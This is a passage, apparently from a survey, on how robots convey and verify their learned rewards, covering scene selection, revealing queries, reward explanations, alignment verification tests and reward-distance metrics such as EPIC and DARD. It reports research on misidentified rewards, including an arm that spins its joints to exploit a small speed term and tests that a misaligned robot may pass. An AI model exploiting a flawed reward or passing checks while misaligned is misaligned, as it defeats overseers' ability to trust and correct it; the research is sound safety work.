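Many scenes reveal almost nothing about a robot's reward. On an empty highway, a self-driving car keeps to its lane and the speed limit whether it is aggressive or cautious, and an arm on an empty desk takes the same path however much weight its reward gives to laptops. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) therefore had the robot choose which scenes to show people, to help them predict what it would do in situations they had never seen.

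They modelled the viewer as someone doing IRL. The robot knows its own weights θ* and shows its best motion in each of n scenes. It picks the scenes that make the viewer's probability for θ* as high as possible:

P(θ* | τ₁, …, τₙ) ∝ P(θ*) · P(τ₁ | θ*) · … · P(τₙ | θ*)

This is Bayesian IRL with a person, instead of the robot, inferring the reward. The robot still needs a model of how the viewer judges whether a motion fits a reward. A perfect viewer would rule out any weights for which the motion was not optimal, but people cannot judge motions that precisely. Huang and colleagues considered two less strict models of the viewer. In one, the viewer rules out weights only if their best motion differs from the motion shown by more than a fixed tolerance. In the other, the viewer rules nothing out but lowers the probability of the weights as this difference, d, grows, in proportion to exp(−λd).

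In an invented example, the robot's true weight on laptop distance is 2, and each viewer initially considers 0, 1 and 2 equally likely. The table shows how far from the laptop the arm would pass under each weight, then the probability each viewer gives the true weight after seeing the robot's motion. The tolerance is 5 cm, and λ is 0.1 per centimetre.

| Scene | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | Perfect viewer | Viewer with a tolerance | Gradual viewer |
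|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop in a far corner | 60 cm | 60 cm | 60 cm | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Crowded desk | 10 cm | 11 cm | 12 cm | 100% | 33% | 37% |
| Clear desk | 10 cm | 25 cm | 40 cm | 100% | 100% | 79% |

A robot that assumes a perfect viewer has no reason to choose the clear desk over the crowded one, but the clear desk is much more informative for the other two viewers.

Huang and colleagues measured the difference between motions in three ways: by their reward, by the average distance between the paths, and by whether they followed the same strategy, such as merging ahead of another car or behind it. They tested the resulting models in a driving simulator with three lanes, one other car and 21,216 possible scenes. The model of a perfect viewer selected only one scene, which was enough to eliminate every alternative, while the others selected several. After watching the selected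 scenes, 161 online participants tried to pick out the car's trajectory from four options in each of six new scenes. Their score depended on whether they were right and how confident they were.

Participants did best when the robot had used the distance between paths with a fixed tolerance, scoring significantly higher than those taught with the perfect-viewer model. However, Huang and colleagues picked this version as the best of five after seeing the results, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage. It was not significantly better than randomly chosen scenes. The number of examples made no apparent difference to scores (correlation 0.03).

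Seeing every strategy mattered more. Participants who saw the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged ahead. They did worse on merging behind than participants who had seen neither manoeuvre. Huang and colleagues then required the examples to cover all the strategies. With this rule, examples chosen using their best viewer model outperformed random scenes, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random scenes that covered all the strategies did not significantly outperform random scenes chosen without the rule.

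These results suggest that people do more than infer a reward and plan with it. They may also copy what they have seen, or first guess which strategy the robot will use. If an arm sometimes passes close to a laptop to avoid a very long detour, showing people only its wide detours could leave them with a worse idea of its behaviour than showing them neither kind of motion.

### Showing successes and failures during teaching

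A robot's motions can also help a teacher choose what to demonstrate next. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) tested this in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* with 26 university staff and students, who taught a simulated robot to cross a grid. The robot had to reach a preferred goal if that goal was close enough, and another goal otherwise.

After every five demonstrations, the system went through four steps:

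1. Learn a reward with maximum-entropy IRL and compute the best policy for it.
2. Simulate the policy from starting points across the grid.
3. Label each motion a success if it ends at a goal that the person has demonstrated, and a failure if it doesn't.
4. Show the person five motions with the same ratio of successes to failures, rounding the number of failures up.

If 5% of all motions fail, for example, the person still sees one failure among the five shown. One group watched these motions after each round of teaching, and the other saw them only at the end. Both groups saw the percentage of starting points from which the robot succeeded, so the study tested whether watching the motions adds anything to seeing that percentage.

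Everyone who saw the robot's motions during teaching brought it to 100%, but four people in the group that didn't see them failed to. Without the motions, people found it hard to tell where the robot needed more teaching. One said they "saw no change" in the score, "so I gave up".

The participants also predicted the robot's behaviour from random starting points. By the end, those who had seen the motions correctly predicted the robot's goal an average of 4.8 times out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the others. For its next move, the averages were 4.0 and 3.3. Both differences were significant, although a processing error had removed six people's data from the goal predictions. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the robot or how mentally demanding they found the task. Participants had no other version to compare theirs with, but the result still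 supports measuring understanding with predictions as well as ratings.

Who picks the motions also matters. Gu and colleagues describe earlier studies by Sena and Howard in which people taught better after seeing motions that showed how far the robot could generalise. Motions from places that people had already taught, or had chosen themselves, did not significantly help. People may not think to look where the robot will fail.

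The grid task's simple definition of success would not be enough for a cup-carrying arm, because an arm that reached the right place by passing over the laptop would count as successful. Rollouts also do not always help teachers, and did not in a 2026 experiment that Merker and colleagues ran with a physical arm.

### Questions that reveal what the robot knows

A robot that asks preference queries already shows people motions, and they infer from these what it has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The question with the highest information gain might compare a low motion that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. The robot will learn about height from the answer, but the person will probably think it is still unsure about stacking.

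To avoid this, the robot needs a short description of what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues take the motions the robot would choose under each set of weights it considers possible, and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature across them. These numbers form a vector, z*. If the robot is sure about stacking but not height, the distance from the stack might have a mean and standard deviation of 0, while height has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

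They assume that people interpret a question in the same way. If a feature varies between the two motions, the robot seems unsure about it, and if the feature stays constant, the robot seems to know. The probability that a robot with knowledge z would ask question Q is then

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

where μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and standard deviation of the features in the two motions shown.

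Suppose one motion has a height of 0.2 and stacks the dishes perfectly, and the other has a height of 0.8 and leaves them a distance of 1 from the stack. The distance from the stack has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, each of which differs from z* by 0.5, so the expression gives exp(−0.5), or 0.61. If both motions stack the dishes perfectly, the question matches z* exactly and the expression gives 1. A person who at first thinks the robot is equally likely to know or not know how to stack would become 62% sure that it doesn't after the first question, or 62% sure that it does after the second. Three questions of the second kind would make them 82% sure that it does.

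The robot chooses the question that maximises

information gain + λ · P(z* | recent questions)

The second term is the probability that the person correctly identifies what the robot has learned, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0, the robot considers only information gain. When λ is positive, the robot's questions gradually reveal more of what it has learned, because there is less information left to gain. Habibian and colleagues proved this for people with fixed preferences who answer consistently.

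The first test used 100 simulated people, each answering 20 questions. With the combined method, the robot learned about as fast as with questions chosen only for information gain, and people learned as much about what the robot knew as with questions chosen only to reveal it. Questions chosen only for information gain were no better than random ones at showing people what the robot had learned, and questions chosen only to reveal this taught the robot no faster than random ones. The simulated people interpreted questions exactly as the method assumes, so these results provide little evidence about whether the assumption is right.

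Two user studies gave some evidence that a robot's questions can show people what it is unsure about. In an online survey, 50 participants watched a robot arm ask revealing questions and correctly judged which features it was unsure about. In person, ten people taught a Fetch arm three tasks, answering eight questions per task from each method. They found the combined method's questions significantly easier and more revealing than those chosen for information gain alone. Their ratings of the final motions did not differ significantly. This is consistent with equally good learning, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

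A second study, with ten new participants, tested whether people could use what the questions revealed. In one task, the experimenters secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions from the combined method, participants recognised that the robot had not learned this but had learned where to put the cup. When the questions were chosen by information gain alone, participants were unsure what the robot had learned about any part of the task.

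In the other task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. People stopped after about six questions with the combined method, but with information gain alone they answered all twelve without ever deciding that the robot was ready. The revealing questions saved people time even though the robot learned no faster.

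### Stating the reward instead

A robot can also state its reward directly, for example by telling the user that distance from the laptop counts twice as much as keeping the cup upright. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah planned to compare explanations that describe features and weights with explanations that show the resulting behaviour. Either kind could help a teacher find gaps in what the robot has learned.

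To compare explanations, researchers need a way to measure whether someone has understood a reward. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures and found that they reflected two kinds of agreement between a person and a robot. Feature alignment is agreement about what matters and how much, while policy alignment is agreement about what to do.

Later experiments used one measure of each kind. For feature alignment, people ranked the features by importance. The score is the number of pairs that the person and the robot put in the same order, divided by the number of distinct pairwise orderings that appear in at least one of the two lists. Suppose the true order is laptop, person, uprightness, and someone answers laptop, uprightness, person. Both lists put the laptop above the other two features, but they disagree about the order of those two. Two pairwise orderings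 appear in both lists and four appear in at least one, so the score is 0.5.

To measure policy alignment, people choose the motion they think the robot would prefer. The score is the normalised reward of that motion under the robot's reward function, which is treated as the true one. In the earlier example with weights of (0.8, 0.2), someone who picks motion C instead of A would score 0.47.

Sanneman and Shah broadly compared ways of explaining a reward to people in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Giving people direct information about the reward was effective whether the reward had few features or many, but full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. For complex rewards, summaries that grouped related features helped people more than any other technique except direct information, and were associated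 with a lower workload. With such a summary, the user might learn that the arm avoids electronics, instead of getting separate weights for the laptop, the phone and the tablet.

Grouping features can also hide important differences. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measured this loss as distortion, separately from the explanation's complexity. Complexity is the number of bits of information that the groups preserve about the original features. Distortion is the average squared error from predicting the reward using only the group.

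Suppose four equally common places on a desk have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. Keeping all four separate takes 2 bits and causes no distortion. Sorting them into two groups takes 1 bit. If one group contains the good places and the other the bad ones, the average rewards are 0.9 and −0.9, and the distortion is 0.01. If the best place is grouped with the worst and the middle two with each other, both averages are 0 and the distortion is 0.82. The second grouping is just as complex as the first, but a viewer can't learn from it where the cup should go.

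Sanneman and colleagues showed people groupings like these as heat maps of a five-by-five grid. Participants ranked the importance of features, planned a path and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. The analysis included 45 of the 51 participants. When rewards were randomly placed, greater distortion was associated with poorer rankings (a correlation of −0.83) and poorer paths (−0.68), and greater complexity with a higher workload (0.53). When rewards changed smoothly across the grid, distortion had a similar effect, but the correlation between complexity and workload was weaker and not significant. All the expected effects appeared when both kinds of grid were analysed together.

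In another experiment, the reward depended on the colour of samples that people collected along a path. Lower distortion again improved people's rankings but did not significantly improve their paths. The heat maps showed the rewards of colours, so participants had to work out what those rewards meant for a route. People who are shown a reward can therefore understand what the robot is rewarded for and still be unable to predict where it will go. To predict that, they may still need to see it move. These experiments used grids and colours, though, and an arm's path may be easier or harder to predict.

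### A driving test for robots

Someone who understands a robot's reward still has to decide whether it is close enough to what they want. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposed checking this with a test made up of a small set of questions, which an aligned robot passes and a misaligned one fails. The test should work for any robot, however it learned its reward.

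They call a robot aligned in a given environment if, from every state, its behaviour earns as much reward as possible under the person's reward function. An approximate version allows a shortfall of up to ε. The robot's reward weights can differ from the person's, as long as every behaviour that is best under the robot's weights is also best under the person's.

To construct the test, the tester compares the best behaviour under the person's reward with each worse alternative. Every comparison gives a condition on the robot's weights w′:

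w′·[φ(best) − φ(alternative)] > 0

The inequality has to be strict because, if ties were allowed, a robot with all its weights at zero would pass even though it could do anything. The tester then drops every condition that follows from the others, which often leaves a short test.

Of the three motions from earlier, A is the best for a person whose weights on laptop and person clearance are (0.8, 0.2). For the robot to rank A above B, its weights must satisfy 0.5w₁ − 0.5w₂ > 0, and to rank A above C, they must satisfy 0.3w₁ − 0.4w₂ > 0.

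| Robot's weights | A minus B | A minus C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.16 | Pass |
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.05 | −0.015 | Fail |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.30 | Pass |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.35 | Pass |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Fail |

The tester only needs to ask the robot whether it prefers A to B and A to C, and does not need to see the weights. In one of Brown and colleagues' grid worlds, two such questions were enough to test any robot that had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. One checked whether the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other whether it would rather walk than enter the water.

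The robot with weights of (0.5, −0.5) passes even though its reward function favours bringing the cup closer to the person. This is correct under the definition, because the robot chooses A here, as the person would. The result does not guarantee that it would do the same on another desk.

### What the guarantee requires

Brown and colleagues' proof assumes that the robot always chooses the best behaviour under some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the person and the robot share. The features can be complicated, and a neural network can learn them, but the test does not cover a robot that uses different features from the person. The tester must also know the person's reward and be able to ask about the robot's weights, rewards, long-run values or preferences between motions.

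Watching a robot act cannot provide an exact guarantee that it is aligned, because a robot that is indifferent between a good action and a bad one may choose the good one during the test and the bad one later. Brown and colleagues developed several ways to choose informative states for such tests. Some were nearly always accurate in simulation, but all of them could let a misaligned robot pass.

Since people can't write down their reward weights, Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's answers to preference queries. The system estimates the person's reward from the answers and turns the most useful questions into a test for the robot. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. In a pilot study with answers from real people, the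 test was 72% accurate. This was only a pilot, but the drop shows how much the method depends on a good estimate of what the person wants.

The result of such a test is also only a pass or a fail, unlike the alignment scores that other researchers have developed.

### Two rewards that produce the same motions

Suppose the laptop is always near the left end of a one-metre desk during teaching and testing. The arm can carry the cup across the desk at 30, 50 or 80 cm from the left edge. One robot has learned to maximise the cup's distance from the laptop, as the user intended, while another has learned to maximise the cup's distance from the left edge. The table gives the scores of the three paths in order.

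| Laptop's position | Scores for distance from the laptop | Scores for distance from the left edge | Paths chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 20, 40, 70 | 30, 50, 80 | Both choose 80 cm |
| 20 cm | 10, 30, 60 | 30, 50, 80 | Both choose 80 cm |
| 90 cm | 60, 40, 10 | 30, 50, 80 | 30 cm and 80 cm |

In the first two scenes, the robots' scores differ by the same amount for every path. The robots therefore choose the same path, rank all the paths in the same order and would answer any preference question about them in the same way. A Boltzmann-rational chooser would also make errors equally often under both rewards. Replaying more motions in these scenes therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards. When the laptop moves to 90 cm, the first robot goes round it, but the second carries the cup within 10 cm of it.

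A single rollout in the third scene would expose the problem, but someone has to think of moving the laptop, and a real home has many other things they could move. Brown and colleagues proved that, in principle, two specially constructed environments are enough to check a robot across infinitely many others with the same states and the same intended reward. No one can do this with a physical arm on a desk, because the tester would need to be able to build any environment, including ones where the robot's actions have different effects, and to learn what the robot would do in every state.

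### Checking the robot's reasons

The two robots would be easy to tell apart if they displayed their reward weights, because one puts all its weight on distance from the laptop and the other puts none there. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) used this idea in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* to find errors in a learned reward before the robot encounters a scene that would expose them.

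The main example is a car that has seen drivers stop for people walking dogs, but has never seen a dog alone. It could have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object. All four rules fit the data, but the drivers intended the third, stopping for pedestrians or dogs.

The tester picks a familiar situation and asks for the reward there and each feature's contribution to it. In a version of the example from Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), a car's explanation gives a contribution of 0.5 to a pedestrian with dogs but only 0.15 to dogs, which suggests that the car might not stop for a dog without a pedestrian. The tester rejects the explanation, and the car generates another from a different reward that also fits the data. The tester chooses the better of the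 two, and the car assigns zero probability to rewards whose explanations conflict with that choice. This repeats until the explanations pass in every test situation.

If the reward is linear and the explanations are random, each choice halves the set of possible rewards on average, so four choices would eliminate over 90% of them. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may not be random, and they also assume that the tester never makes a mistake.

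They tested the method in five simulated tasks in which some features always occurred together during training but not afterwards. Adding more ranked trajectories from the same source stopped helping after 128 for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, but feedback on explanations did help. In a task based on the earlier lava example, it raised the average reward from −7.72 to −2.50, which was the best possible. In the task with the dogs, the average reward rose from −4.19 to −2.01, just below the best possible value of −2.00.

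These gains depended on what the explanations showed. The successful version showed whether each feature raised or lowered the reward. Another version showed only how strongly each feature affected the reward, as many saliency maps do. In the dog task, this version showed that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them, and it reduced the average reward to −15.6, much worse than with no explanations.

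The comparison method received no feedback beyond ranked trajectories, so the experiments do not show whether explanations are more useful than the same number of questions about new scenes. The feedback on explanations was also simulated, whereas a real tester would have to understand the features and notice when a contribution is wrong. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that explanations in ordinary language could make this easier, but they leave that to future work, along with guarantees that allow for the tester's errors. In Sanneman and Shah's experiments, people understood rewards with more features less well, so testers are likely to make more errors on the complicated rewards that most need checking.

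## 2020–2025: plotting and scoring the reward function itself

Between 2020 and 2025, researchers also examined the reward function itself, either by plotting the rewards it gives or by calculating how close it is to the intended one. Plots can cover states that the robot never visits, while rollouts and test questions check the reward only in situations that someone chose to show.

### What a reward map shows

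A reward map colours each position or state by its reward. In the earlier desk example, one robot had learned to keep the cup away from the laptop and another to keep it away from the left edge, but both took the same path. A map of the whole desk reveals the difference, here with the laptop 20 cm from the left edge:

| Position on the desk | 0 cm | 20 cm (laptop) | 50 cm | 80 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
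| Reward for distance from the laptop | 20 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Reward for distance from the left edge | 0 | 20 | 50 | 80 |

The first map has its lowest value over the laptop. The second has its lowest value at the edge of the desk and no dip at the laptop, so a viewer can see that something is wrong.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give a similar example with three places. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the robot has learned the order A, C, B. The robot correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the place the user likes least.

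A reward map also helps to locate the fault when a robot moves badly. The reward may be wrong, or the planner may have failed to find a good motion, and a rollout can look the same in both cases.

The main limitation is that a picture has only two dimensions. The simulated arm described earlier has a state of 109 numbers, so a map of where its hand can go, like the feature maps made for FERRET, has to hold other variables fixed, such as the tilt of the cup. If the reward is wrong only when the cup is tilted, a map drawn with the cup upright won't show the error.

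### Finding which inputs affect the reward

When a reward has too many inputs to plot, a developer can at least find out which ones affect it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied three tools to learned rewards:

- **Gradient saliency** measures how much the reward changes when one input changes slightly. For a linear reward this is just the feature's weight, but for a neural network it can differ from state to state.
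- **Occlusion maps** show how much the reward changes when each part of an image is blurred.
- **Counterfactual inputs** are handmade scenes, including some that would never occur, which test a guess about how the reward works.

Michaud and colleagues first used a grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. A network learned to predict this reward from two images, one from before each move and one from after. It should have used the first image to find the goal and the second to check that the agent was on it, but the saliency maps showed that it relied almost entirely on the second. They guessed that the network predicted a reward of 1 whenever the goal wasn't visible in the second image, since the agent covers the goal on reaching it.

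Counterfactual inputs supported this guess. With the goal removed from the scene, the network gave a reward near 1 although the agent had reached nothing. With goals in both corners, it gave a reward near 0 when the agent reached one of them.

An agent trained with this faulty reward in a grid with two goals did almost as well as one trained with the true reward. The faulty reward was near 0 at a goal and slightly negative everywhere else, so going to a goal was still the best choice. The fault would matter in a grid with an object that removes all the goals, because the agent would go straight to that object.

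Two Atari games showed a similar mismatch. In Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display changes one step later, it depended on the ball. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier and left the Breakout reward unchanged, but the agent trained on the Breakout reward had the larger drop in score, 37% compared with 24% for the agent trained on the Seaquest reward. Agents trained on the true rewards also did worse without the display, so the learned rewards may not explain all of these losses.

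Michaud and colleagues concluded that the tools can predict when a reward's values will change in a new environment, but are poor at predicting whether the reward will still lead to good behaviour there. Rescaling a reward changes every value without affecting behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states sends the robot to the wrong place, even if the two values barely change. The researchers also warned that the tools may miss some problems and so give people a false sense of security.

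*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses heat maps over images of robot manipulation to show which areas a reward model depended on. When trained on 150 samples of human feedback, the model depended heavily on irrelevant areas, such as the robot's arm and the background. With 300 samples, it depended slightly more on the objects but still heavily on the arm.

Another option is to learn a reward that people can read. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) describes rewards written as decision trees. In a pole-balancing task, the agent learned from the reward to balance the pole but not to stay within the desired part of the track. With a decision tree, developers could more easily find this error before training the agent.

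*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) instead shows a motion beside an altered version of it, with the reward for each. These comparisons were informative but did not give a perfect understanding of the reward, and the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

### Accurate rewards that fail on an arm

Checking a reward only on familiar motions can be misleading. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward networks for three simulated arm tasks on 52,326 comparisons per task, generated from a known true reward. They tested each network on new comparisons, then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

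| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most spoons in the training data approached the mouth from the front. The network learned that the reward rises as the spoon approaches the mouth, but not that it should fall once the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and sometimes behind it. A reward map that extended behind the head could have shown this error before the robot moved.

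In the reaching task, the trained arm folded up and spun. Saliency maps showed that the learned reward rose slightly with joint speed, and spinning moved the joints so fast that this small effect added up to a large reward. Tien and colleagues found the explanation after seeing the arm fail, by plotting each feature's range alongside its effect on the reward.

### Why a correct reward can look wrong

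A reward map can also look alarming when the reward is fine. One cause is the potential shaping described earlier. As a formula, the shaped reward for a move is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the robot takes action a in state s and ends up in s′. Φ is the potential, an arbitrary score for each state, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this shaping never changes which policies are best. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a different policy best in some environments.

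Suppose the desk is a grid with two rows and three columns. The front row contains the start, the laptop and the goal, in that order, and the back row is empty. The arm moves the cup one square at a time, never diagonally. It loses 1 for entering the laptop's square, gains 1 for reaching the goal, and gets 0 for any other move. The laptop's square has a potential of 3 and every other square has a potential of 0, with γ = 1.

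| Move or path | Original reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to laptop | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Laptop to goal | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Whole path over the laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole detour through the back row | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A map of the highest reward for entering each square now makes the laptop look like the best place on the desk. The robot still takes the detour because it loses the extra 3 when it leaves the laptop's square.

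If an engineer added the 3 when the robot entered the laptop's square but did not subtract it when the robot left, the path over the laptop would earn 3 and the robot would take it. The map would look the same with or without the subtraction. Gleave and colleagues drew more detailed maps that divide each square into triangles, one for each direction in which the agent can leave. Such a map would show the penalty for leaving the laptop's square, but it is harder to read.

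### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed converting a reward into a simpler equivalent before plotting it. Their method searches for the potential that minimises a cost when added to the learned reward. They used two main kinds of cost:

- **Sparsity** is the average absolute value of the reward, which is low when most moves earn nothing.
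- **Smoothness** is the average change in reward from one move to the next, which is low when the reward varies gradually.

They also tried a logarithmic version of each. The method only needs to calculate the reward of a move, so it works with any kind of reward model.

The desk grid has 12 possible moves if the delivery ends at the goal. The absolute values of the rewards add up to 4 in the original version and 13 in the shaped version, so the search would reject the shaped version. It could find a simpler reward function with a total of 2, where each move into the laptop's square has a reward of −1 and every other move has a reward of 0. This function omits the reward for reaching the goal because every completed delivery would receive it, so it doesn't affect the choice of path.

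Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on 10-by-10 grids. One reward was 1 at a goal in the corner, and another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They obscured these patterns with several potentials, including random ones, and the method recovered rewards close to the originals.

Simplification worked less well on learned rewards. For rewards learned from simulated preferences, the goal tended to stand out a little more after simplification, but the maps were still noisy and hard to understand. Rewards learned from simulated demonstrations differed even more from the true ones, and removing the shaping did not fix this.

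They also used mountain car, a task in which a car has to climb a hill. Because it has infinitely many possible moves, they plotted the reward over time during expert drives, an approach researchers later applied to robot video. Simplifying the learned rewards made the curves clearer but left some noise. The noise did not appear when they shaped the true reward themselves and then simplified it, so it was probably real error in the learned rewards rather than harmless shaping.

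The curves do not show whether these errors would change what the car does. Jenner and Gleave themselves judged the plots, so it is unknown whether simplification would help other people spot a wrong reward.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed a numerical comparison called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, and it can be at most 1. The calculation has two steps:

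1. Convert each reward to a standard form without shaping. For a move from s to s′, start with its reward, add γ times the average reward for moves from s′, subtract the average reward for moves from s, and subtract γ times the average reward for all moves.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

Suppose the cup can be in only two places, over the laptop or elsewhere. Each move that ends over the laptop reduces the reward by 1. The shaped version again gives the position over the laptop a potential of 3, with γ = 1. All four moves are equally common.

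| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere to elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Elsewhere to laptop | −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Laptop to elsewhere | 0 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Laptop to laptop | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the second row, the shaped reward is 2. The average shaped reward is −2 for moves from the laptop, 1 for moves from elsewhere and −0.5 overall, so the standard form is 2 − 2 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The two rewards have the same standard form, so their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0. A reward of +1 for ending over the laptop would have a correlation of −1 with the original and a distance of 1.

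EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that don't affect a robot's current behaviour. In one three-by-three grid, two reward functions led to the same path when every move worked as intended, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. One included a large penalty for falling off a cliff. If the agent could slip, that penalty would make it worth taking a path with lower rewards farther from the edge.

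Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small enough distance between two rewards limits regret, if the sample covers the moves that robots with either reward would make. In a simulated maze, two learned rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced near-expert behaviour, while two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, produced poor behaviour. The same was true in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

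Like regret, these distances require the true reward, which is unknown for a real user. Gleave and colleagues suggested comparing several learned rewards with one another, since a result that several methods produce is more likely to be correct. But the methods could all make the same mistake, particularly if they learned from the same demonstrations.

### How the choice of moves affects the distance

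The distance also depends on which moves are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matched the true one except that it gave an even larger reward near a distant spot behind the wall. An agent trained on Mirage performed badly, yet Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.02 when they sampled random moves and almost 0 when they sampled an expert's moves, because both samples rarely included that spot. With a mixture of the two, the distance rose to 0.40.

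Tien and colleagues found a similar problem with the arm tasks. When they compared the rewards on movements from the training data, those learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect preferences, but they were farther from it on movements the robots made after training.

Another weakness of EPIC's first step is that it averages over moves between all pairs of states, including impossible moves. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward for this move could be anything, since no such move appears in the training data.

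"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tested the effect on a simulated reaching arm. EPIC gave a distance from the true reward of 0.165 for a reward learned from preferences and 0.182 for one learned directly from reward values, so the first looked slightly better. But an arm trained on the first earned a true reward of only 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the second. The paper's own measure, DARD, uses a model of how the environment responds to avoid comparing rewards on most impossible moves, and it ranked the two rewards correctly.

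DARD works poorly when nearby moves have almost the same reward. Wulfe and colleagues say this can happen with robots that act in small time steps and have a smooth reward, such as one based on distance to a goal. A cup-carrying arm rewarded for its distance from a laptop could easily have the same problem.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticised EPIC's guarantee because it covers only the best policy for each reward. They defined worst-case regret over all pairs of policies and showed that EPIC does not bound it. Their family of distances bounds this regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees low worst-case regret and a large distance guarantees high worst-case regret. Each distance is specific to one environment, however, and gives no guarantee if the environment changes.

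Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) that the STARC distances also take much more computation. They found that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the sample contains only a small share of the possible moves. For example, a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 possible moves if jumps between any two squares count, but an agent limited to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 of them. Their alternative is more robust to missing moves, and they included simulated robot manipulation in their tests.

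### Scoring a reward with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score that replaces the true reward with a person's ranking of motions. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well this ranking agrees with the one produced by the reward function:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs of motions that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

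In their example, a self-driving car has four options. One is a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Option | Reward | Rank by reward | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four options form six pairs. The rankings order five of them the same way and reverse only the pair of taking the gamble and staying parked. There are no ties, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

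Without ties, the score is the pairwise win rate on a different scale. Ordering five of six pairs correctly is a win rate of 83%, and doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 0.67. Like the win rate, the score counts every pair equally. In the example with places A, B and C, a robot scores 0.33 whether it swaps B and C or swaps A and B, but only the second swap sends it to the wrong place.

Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential shaping never affects the score if the motions in each pair start from the same state, or from the same distribution of states. If they start from different states, the difference in potential between those states could reverse how the reward function ranks the two motions.

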